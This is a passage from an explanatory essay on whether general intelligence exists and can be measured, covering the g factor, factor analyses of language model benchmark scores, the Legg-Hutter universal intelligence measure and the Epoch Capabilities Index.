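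The extra correlation within each pair led psychologists to a hierarchy. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which they have already learned. In 1993, John Carroll surveyed factor studies and arranged their results in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory grew out of this work. Its recent version has about 16 broad abilities, including short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed, and each covers narrower skills. Fluid reasoning, for example, includes quantitative reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from this theory, so their list reflects how people happen to differ from one another.

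### Three explanations of one table

You can't tell from a table of correlations what caused them. Spearman thought that each person has a certain amount of g and uses it on every test. He described g as a kind of mental energy, while later psychologists have suggested that it is processing speed, neural efficiency or a particular network in the brain.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. He assumed that each test draws on many small, independent mental processes, so two tests correlate when they share some of them. If there are 20 processes and each of the four tests draws equally on ten, the correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by ten. The table above results if vocabulary and reading share six processes, arithmetic and algebra share six, and each verbal test shares four with each numerical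 test. These overlaps are possible even if no process contributes to all four tests. For example, eight processes could each serve three tests, four could each serve either both verbal tests or both numerical tests, and eight could each serve a single test. The first component would still account for 60% of the variance, even without a general ability.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out independent and then strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child new words. Suppose the four abilities have independent starting potentials, and each then gains 28% of the level of the other ability in its pair and 10% of the level of each of the remaining two. Once growth settles, the correlations are 0.60 within pairs and 0.41 across them, almost the same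 as in the earlier table. In this case, g is a product of development rather than a quantity people are born with.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical pattern "psychometric g" and a single capacity that would cause it "psychological g". Thomson and the mutualists accept the pattern, at least in a limited form, but deny that such a capacity exists.

People who believe in a general capacity can point out that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Krakauer also cites a finding that g scores from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so g is unlikely to be an accident of one particular set. But an index can be stable and predict outcomes without causing them. A consumer price index, for example, predicts fairly well what a particular basket of groceries will cost, but it doesn't cause the prices.

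In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner rejected the single score and proposed several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily ones, as well as an understanding of other people and of oneself. His practical objection to a single score is reasonable, because a total doesn't show whether somebody is better with words or with numbers, and that contrast accounts for a fifth of the variation in the table above. His claim that the intelligences are separate is harder to defend, since people with better verbal skills tend to have better spatial skills too. The evidence against separate musical and bodily intelligences is weaker because ordinary intelligence tests mostly leave them out.

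### Differences within a population

All of these explanations concern differences between people. In a town of identical people, everybody would get the same score on each test, so there would be no correlations and no g factor, but the inhabitants could still read, reason and run a business. A strong common factor can also appear in things nobody would call generally intelligent, such as pocket calculators. If someone gave calculators with different processor speeds timed tests of addition, multiplication and square roots, the faster ones would score higher on every test, and nearly all the variation would fall on the first component.

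A single person or machine therefore doesn't have a g factor, only a score relative to some population. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that reported a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer mentions one in mice. Each result describes differences among members of one species on tests designed for that species. It doesn't put a dog and an orangutan on the same scale, or show that whatever makes one mouse outperform another also makes one person outperform another.

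Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "AGI" in this psychometric sense, to mean positive correlations among AI systems' scores on different tasks. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it has a consequence most people would find strange. Because the correlations can appear at any level of ability, a group of weak models could show artificial general intelligence, while one extremely capable model considered alone could not.

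Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every member of the population lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on storing new memories, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores or contribute to the general factor. Models could therefore show a very strong general factor while all lacking an ability that any child has.

### Factor studies of language models

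Ilić and Gignac carried out the best-known early study, on models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in humans.

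Part of the difference came from the tests. Random error normally weakens correlations, but these scores contained little of it because many tests had hundreds or thousands of questions and fatigue doesn't affect models. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, because none covered spatial ability. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, so test length doesn't explain the whole difference.

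Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four broad human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the model they built on this division gave no interpretable result. Besides the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. Machines' abilities may therefore not divide the way human abilities do, which is a reason to be careful with any profile that scores machines on human categories. The ten scores may still be useful.

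Later studies with other benchmarks also found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found it in Hugging Face's public rankings, along with an additional link between two knowledge-heavy benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this as a shortcoming of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. That explanation is as plausible as the alternative, that the models have a general ability.

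### The rise and fall of the first component

Krakauer's study, dated April 2026, adds the dimension of time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to GPT-5 at OpenAI and from the first Claude to Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic, with others from Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. He used 14 benchmarks, but developers rarely run old tests on new models, so 58% of the cells in his table are empty. Most of his analysis therefore depends on the 19 models that have scores on all of five benchmarks:

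- MMLU, which tests general knowledge;
- GSM8K, school arithmetic in words;
- MATH, competition mathematics;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks;
- GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions.

Across these 19 models the first component accounts for 90% of the variation, and all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the calculation within each period, once with all five benchmarks and once without GPQA Diamond:

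| Period | Models | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 (7 with five benchmarks) | 92% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not calculated |

He attributes the fall in the first component's share to laboratories finding different ways to improve their models. In 2023, he says, every laboratory was training larger models on more text, so models differed mainly in how far they had taken that approach. Later, some laboratories built models from many specialised parts, some trained for programming, and some trained models to reason at length before answering.

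The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 64% comes from four models, which can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor for this period. The size he gives for it, 1.88 units, also can't be right as stated, because the first component already accounts for 64% of the four units available, or 2.56, and the two add up to 4.44.

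The drop from 92% to 77% comes from comparing two groups of seven models. Krakauer calls it real divergence because the models within each period came out only months apart, but he does not test whether a drop of that size could arise by chance in such small groups. A ceiling effect could also explain it. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models bunch up near the top of a test, the real differences between them shrink and accidental ones matter more. This lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised. Krakauer discusses the ceiling effect elsewhere in the paper but does not rule it out as a cause of the decline.

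When he adds models one at a time in order of release, without dividing them into periods, the first component of the four benchmarks' scores stays above 90% of the variance. He attributes this to the early models, which were bad at everything and so keep the correlations high.

After removing the first component, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing an equally weighted total leaves five remainders that must sum to zero. If they are of similar size, their average correlation is −0.25 whatever the models are like, so arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with advanced science, and school arithmetic correlates with programming, which suggests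 two clusters. But when he removes only the general improvement over time, every pair still correlates positively. School arithmetic and advanced science correlate at 0.47, so models that are unusually good at one for their date tend to be good at the other.

Krakauer finally suggests that the general factor changed in character because models began handing procedural work to tools such as code interpreters. His evidence is that the direction of the first component shifts by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, is added to the data. This explanation remains a guess, because his scores don't show which models used tools and the benchmarks date from when models were tested without them.

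### Size, training data and time

Language models can show a strong general factor without having a single general ability. Suppose each model consists of a thousand unrelated skills, each learned from its own portion of the training text. A larger model trained on more text will be better at nearly all of them. Across large and small models, every skill will then correlate with every other, as the calculators' timed scores did, and factor analysis will find one dominant factor.

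Krakauer lists further reasons to expect this, which together make the models unlike any human population. Companies design each model to improve on its predecessors, so early models are worse at everything than later ones. The models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers know the benchmarks and work to raise the scores.

Researchers can remove some of these influences. Release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. After he subtracted that trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77% and every correlation stayed positive, so progress over time explains only part of the factor. He could not remove the effect of model size because developers had published the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, for only 13 of the 39 models.

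In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were largest among small models. If the relationship were a straight line, size would explain about 29% of the variation in general scores (0.54 squared). The rest could come from better data, longer training or more careful tuning, each of which can also improve many unrelated skills at once.

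*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined size in more detail, using over 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks. Many models in such a collection are altered copies of a few originals, so 4,000 models are much weaker evidence than 4,000 people would be. The analysis therefore controlled for who had submitted each model and how they had tuned it. The general factor still rose steadily with size. Once the general factor was accounted for, size made little difference to most of what was specific to each benchmark. The clearest exception was a test of professional and academic knowledge, on which larger models had an additional advantage, presumably because they can store more facts.

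Tuning had narrower effects. After accounting for the general factor, models tuned in the standard way to follow instructions did much better on the instruction-following benchmark and apparently worse on a benchmark of informal reasoning, though the second result was much less stable. This is some evidence of a trade-off, but the comparison used existing models built by different people, so other differences between the models may be responsible. A better test would train copies of one model on one kind of task and measure how their performance on other kinds changes. If a single ability were responsible, improving it should raise performance on nearly all of them.

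Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor is least helpful for comparing the top models, which is where people most want to use it. Ranking models by the general factor broadly preserves the order of the public ranking, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there. But of the models in the top 1%, only one stayed in the top 1%. A buyer can rely on the general factor to tell a strong model from a weak one, but would need other evidence to judge which of two leading models is more generally intelligent.

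### Whether general intelligence exists

Some scientists say general intelligence does not exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan", told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. For example, young children's minds are changing fast, which makes them quick, flexible learners but poor at long-term planning. She expects similar trade-offs in machines.

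Gopnik's example is strong evidence against a single ability that is best for everything. But it is compatible with the positive manifold, because it compares children with adults, while Spearman's correlations compare people of about the same age. Adults who plan well may also tend to learn well, even if people lose some flexibility as they grow up.

The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan objects in the same article that the tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus classes, which hardly anybody could have done a few hundred years ago, and he attributes this to accumulated knowledge and different priorities rather than greater intelligence. His point makes comparisons across generations doubtful, though it doesn't explain away correlations among people who grew up at the same time. The same doubt applies to comparing generations of AI models,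 since a new one comes out every few months and developers adjust their training to the latest benchmarks.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that the term means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

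Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he thinks the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He responded to LeCun's example by saying it is amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

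Hassabis's theoretical argument proves less than he needs. A laptop with unlimited memory and time could also run any program, including any learning program, but that doesn't make it as intelligent as a person. The two differ in what they can learn with limited resources, and Hassabis has conceded that limited systems are specialised. His point about chess is better. People learned chess and aircraft design even though nothing in human evolution required either, so whatever evolution gave them is useful far beyond the tasks it evolved for.

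LeCun's chess example shows that people's skill is far below the best possible, but Hassabis is talking about the range of things they can learn, which includes chess and thousands of other games. A stronger argument for LeCun's side is that people choose examples from the things they can learn and seldom think of problems no human mind could grasp, so human intelligence looks wider to them than it is. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* attributes a version of this argument to a paper LeCun co-wrote two months later.

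LeCun and Hassabis agree that human intelligence is limited and disagree mainly about whether something so limited should be called general. The g factor can't resolve this disagreement, because people's abilities could correlate strongly even if everyone were confined to a narrow range of tasks, or weakly even if everyone had an enormous range.

LeCun had made the same complaint before, in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". The later paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), calls its goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they can do, and can also fill in the gaps where humans are incapable. The paper wants AI to specialise,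 and a system could meet this definition by learning one speciality after another. But a system able to learn every important human skill would have a very wide range, which is most of what Hassabis means by "general". Somebody would also still have to decide which skills are important.

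## Putting intelligence on a scale

People often talk about intelligence as if it came in amounts. They say that one model is smarter than another, that the gap between two companies' models has doubled, or that a superintelligence would be ten times smarter than a person. Even if LeCun and Hassabis agreed on what "general" means, they might still be unable to check these claims, because each needs a different kind of scale.

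### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale shows only order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far the winner was ahead of the runner-up. The levels that Morris and colleagues propose, from Emerging to Superhuman, are ordinal. An Expert system ranks above a Competent one, but the levels alone don't show whether the step from Competent to Expert is larger than the step from Expert to Virtuoso.

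An interval scale also makes differences comparable. The difference between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the difference between 10 and 20, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the differences are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on both scales is set by convention. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, which gives a different ratio. On a ratio scale, such as length or duration, zero means none of the quantity, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task in any unit of time.

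| Scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any that keep the order | "A is smarter than B" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | A new zero and a new unit | "The gap between A and B has doubled" |
| Ratio | Length | A new unit | "A is ten times smarter than B" |

The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew these distinctions in 1946. They let a reader quickly check a claim by changing the numbers in a way the scale allows and seeing whether the claim is still true.

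Chen's estimate that OpenAI had come 80% of the way to AGI is a ratio of two differences, the distance covered and the whole distance, so an interval scale would be enough for it. A kettle that has warmed from 20 to 84 °C is 80% of the way to boiling, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But the percentage depends on the starting point. If the kettle had started at 0 °C, it would be 84% of the way. Chen's figure likewise needs a starting point, an end point and a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress.

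IQ is the most familiar measure of intelligence, but it is a poor one for machines. As Legg and Hutter (2007) recount in *Universal Intelligence*, psychologists first calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Mental age makes no sense for adults, so modern tests compare people with a larger group and fit the results to a bell curve with an average of 100. With the usual American standard deviation of 15 points, only about one person in eight billion would have an IQ above 195, so an IQ of 300 would have no meaning because there would be no people at that level to compare with. Legg and Hutter add that the population of machines keeps changing as technology advances, so they wanted an absolute measure that doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

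### The Legg-Hutter score

Their measure starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent then chooses an action.

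Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. In their framework, an agent always tries to collect reward, but different environments reward different things, so the framework covers almost any game, puzzle or test.

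The success of agent π in environment μ is the total reward it can expect to collect there, written V(π, μ). If the game never ends, this total could be infinite, but counting rewards only up to a deadline would favour some agents over others. For example, an agent that earns 0.9 per round has 90 after 100 rounds. An agent that earns 0.2 per round while exploring for 80 rounds, then 1.0 per round, has 36 after 100 rounds, but by round 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so how much early rewards matter depends on the environment.

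The range of environments, E, includes every such environment that a computer program could simulate. An environment can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, or the weights would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter give each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

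Multiplying each weight by the agent's expected reward and adding up the results gives the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them would score 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875. A specialist that earned a perfect 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score only 0.125.

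Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, a specialist of this kind, below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations. An agent that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher, because it can learn to alternate between two actions when alternating earns the reward. An agent that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. For example, it gives up a small reward for resting at the foot of a playground slide to climb up and earn a larger one for sliding down. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

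### No free lunch

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that make the simpler guess.

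They also use this preference to answer the no-free-lunch theorems, which some critics think make a universal measure of intelligence impossible. Suppose a program has seen a hundred zeros and must predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every sequence of 101 digits is equally likely, the next digit is 0 exactly half the time, so a program that continues patterns does no better than one that always expects them to break. The theorems extend this result to all learning methods.

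Legg and Hutter reply that their measure does not treat all problems equally. Printing 101 zeros normally takes a shorter program than printing 100 zeros followed by a one, so the measure gives the all-zero sequence more weight, and an agent that predicts another zero scores higher. They concede that some other theorem of this type might limit how well any computable agent can score, though they know of none.

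The reply is correct, but it relies on an assumption about which problems matter. Someone who gave irregular environments more weight would get a different ranking, and mathematics alone can't show that they were wrong. The best reason to favour simple environments is that the world has so far contained many regularities that people could learn.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No computer program can calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never stop.

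Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence, which is useful in mathematics even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. For a practical test, they suggest sampling environments and using a measure of complexity that also includes a program's running time.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test, the C-Test, from letter sequences whose complexity he could calculate. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. According to Legg and Hutter, the test gave reasonable results when people took it. Their main criticism is that it only tests prediction, whereas an agent in the world also has to act and deal with the consequences.

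The score also does not account for the computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They would call even an impossibly large table of prepared answers intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Under Chollet's definition, such a table would not be intelligent, because somebody supplied all its skill in advance.

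### A score with a ceiling

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. At every step it considers all the environments that fit what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody could build it, because it needs the same uncomputable complexities as the score.

Even AIXI scores less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the environments include one that always gives the full reward and one that never gives any, so no agent can score exactly 0 or exactly 1. This means no agent can score ten times as high as one that scores more than 0.1.

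The limit can be much tighter than that. Leike and Hutter mention a natural way to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. With those weights, no agent could be even twice as intelligent as a random one. This is not what people mean by "twice as intelligent", and it shows that ratios between scores are misleading. Subtracting 1/2 from every score, so that random behaviour counts as zero, would leave the differences unchanged but change the ratios. Two agents with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would then have 0.1 and 0.4, and the better one would seem four times as intelligent instead of one and a half times.

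Differences between scores can also be misleading, because complex environments have very small weights. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about one part in 10^301 to an agent's score. Practical human jobs are presumably far more complex than chess, so an agent could get much better at one with hardly any change in its score.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about AIXI. AIXI is the best possible agent on average, but it starts with no particular knowledge of Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's driving software would be a better choice, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

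### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter note that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, because a translator can run the old machine's programs on the new one. They expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

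Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and another to no reward at all, and they choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Agents that choose the rewarded action first score more than 0.999, and those that choose the unrewarded one score less than 0.001.

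AIXI designed for an ordinary machine scores close to zero if its first action happens to be the wrong one. Leike and Hutter also prove that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the top under some choice of machine. AIXI can even score badly by the ordinary standard if its designer gives it a bad machine of its own. Such a machine can make AIXI predict that any departure from a fixed routine will end all reward, so it follows the routine and never discovers that the prediction is wrong.

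Leike and Hutter's conclusion that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" seems too strong in practice. An exam that gives one question 99.9% of the marks is a bad exam, but it doesn't make all exams arbitrary. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines they use in their argument unnatural.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. It is not enough to require that a machine need only a short translator to run the programs of some standard machine, because the translator needs only ten extra bits for a machine that keeps AIXI in its routine as long as AIXI expects at least a thousandth of the possible reward from following it. Somebody also has to choose the standard machine. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore gives an exact ranking once somebody has chosen a reference machine, and that choice in effect sets how much each task counts.

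### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every attempt to reduce intelligence to one number depends on arbitrary choices of this sort. They reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings roughly on a single line from less to more intelligent. The usual account of AI progress, from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence, assumes such a line. Predictions of exponential growth in intelligence also assume one, because only a quantity can grow exponentially.

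They ask the reader to imagine building the scale by listing the types of task, deciding how much each counts, testing a system on all of them and combining the results. This Model X of intelligence might give the system a score of 3.56, but someone could always produce a Model Y that was about as plausible and gave a very different score.

Like Chollet and LeCun, they consider human intelligence specialised, so using it as the standard doesn't solve this problem. Judging dolphins by their abilities on land is no fairer than judging people by their inability to echolocate. Apes are bad at spelling but presumably have some general intelligence. It is also unclear how to compare human abilities with each other, such as vision, which requires extremely complex processing, and solving verbal puzzles.

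Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goal and environment a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to count and weigh all possible goals and environments.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI can be superhuman and subhuman at once, sometimes within the same field. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions but give an absurd answer after a change to the picture that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. In response, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently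 to real image features that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody considers evidence that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude from this that neither one bizarre failure nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue convincingly that no scale is uniquely correct, but a scale can still be useful. They say that a single number loses a great deal of information when abilities are weakly correlated. Studies of the g factor found that language models' scores on different tests correlate strongly, so one number may summarise differences among models fairly well. It is much less suitable for comparing a model with a person, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern.

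They also expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. This doesn't follow from AI having an unusual profile of abilities, because a system could be much better at mathematics than at making sense of a cluttered room and still beat every person at both.

### Comparing systems without weights

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights at all, like the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Suppose three systems take tests in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, each marked out of 100:

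| System | Mathematics | Programming | Visual puzzles | Average with equal weights | Average if visual puzzles count for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 80 | 66.7 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 85 | 91.7 | 90 |

A leads B with equal weights, but B leads if visual puzzles count for half and the other two tests for a quarter each. The two systems tie when visual puzzles count for 37.5%. The scores alone don't determine which weighting is right, so whether A is smarter than B depends on the purpose.

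C has the highest score on every test, so it dominates A and B and beats them under any weights. Dominance needs only an ordinal scale for each test and doesn't depend on how one combines the scores. If one multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root instead of adding them, B overtakes A even with equal weights, by 66.0 to 62.4. C still comes first, as it would under any method that gives credit for higher scores.

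The list of tasks has to be limited, however. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do better than another in some computable environments without doing worse in others. For any agent, one can construct an environment that gives full reward for taking the same action as that agent at a certain point and no reward for any other action. Some environments therefore reward only doing nothing, and in those an agent that does nothing outperforms a brilliant one. Such environments are irrelevant to most practical questions, but excluding them requires deciding which tasks matter.

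Superintelligence is usually a slightly weaker condition than dominance over people, since a system only has to exceed them in "virtually all" cognitive domains. This allows a few exceptions, so someone has to decide how many there can be and how important. Many people would refuse to call a system superintelligent if the exceptions included the ability to learn from experience, however many other domains it was ahead in.

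The other part of the definition, that the system "far exceeds" humans, depends on the size of the gap as well as the ranking. C outscores A by 55 points on visual puzzles but by only 5 in mathematics. If the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, C also makes half as many errors as A in mathematics, which could matter a lot to somebody who relies on the answers. A test with a maximum score of 100 also can't show that any system is far better than one that scores 95.

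A claim of superintelligence therefore needs a separate scale for each domain, extending well beyond the best human performance, and a margin that counts as "far". Some domains are easy to put on a scale. Time and cost have true zeros, so we can meaningfully say that a system designs a circuit of the same quality ten times faster than an engineer. But people may only be able to agree on which of two novels or political judgements is better, if they can agree at all.

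### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can estimate a scale from test results instead of choosing weights in advance. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed item response theory to do this. Its statistical models separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

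score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that shows how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%.

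Nobody knows C, D or α beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores.

The method works because many models have scores on some of the same benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 88% on that benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and the newest scores 88% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, each model is two units above the one before it, so the newest is four units above the oldest, even though those two have no benchmark in common.

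### Differences and ratios on the index

The formula uses only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change its predictions. Neither does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

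The two versions give different ratios between the same two models' scores. On the scale in the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66% more. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they score 125.7 and 149.6, a difference of 19%. Neither percentage is meaningful, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

Comparisons of differences change much less between the two scales. OpenAI's o1-mini, released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored about halfway between them on both, at 53% of the distance on the first scale and 46% on the second. These figures would match exactly if only the zero and the unit had changed. They presumably differ because the two versions of the scale use different collections of scores.

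Within the statistical model, equal gains on the index also multiply the ratio of correct to incorrect answers on any one benchmark by the same amount. With a slope of 1, each unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so it rises from 1 (a score of 50%) to 2.7 (73%) and then 7.4 (88%). Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

This meaning depends on assuming that the same type of S-shaped curve fits every benchmark. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, one could stretch part of the capability scale, adjust the curves to match and fit the scores equally well. Only the order of the models would then be certain. The index is an interval scale to the extent that the assumed curve is right. Ho and colleagues' predictions are fairly accurate for benchmarks with plenty of data, accounting for 81% of the variation on average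 where there are more than 40 scores.

The same gain in capability can also raise scores by very different amounts on different tests. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. It scored 87% on competition mathematics problems, up from 7%, but only 25% on the harder FrontierMath, up from 1%. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate. At that rate, a 20-point gain would correspond to tasks 16 times as long. This ratio is meaningful for working times, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 16 times as intelligent.

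### What one index leaves out

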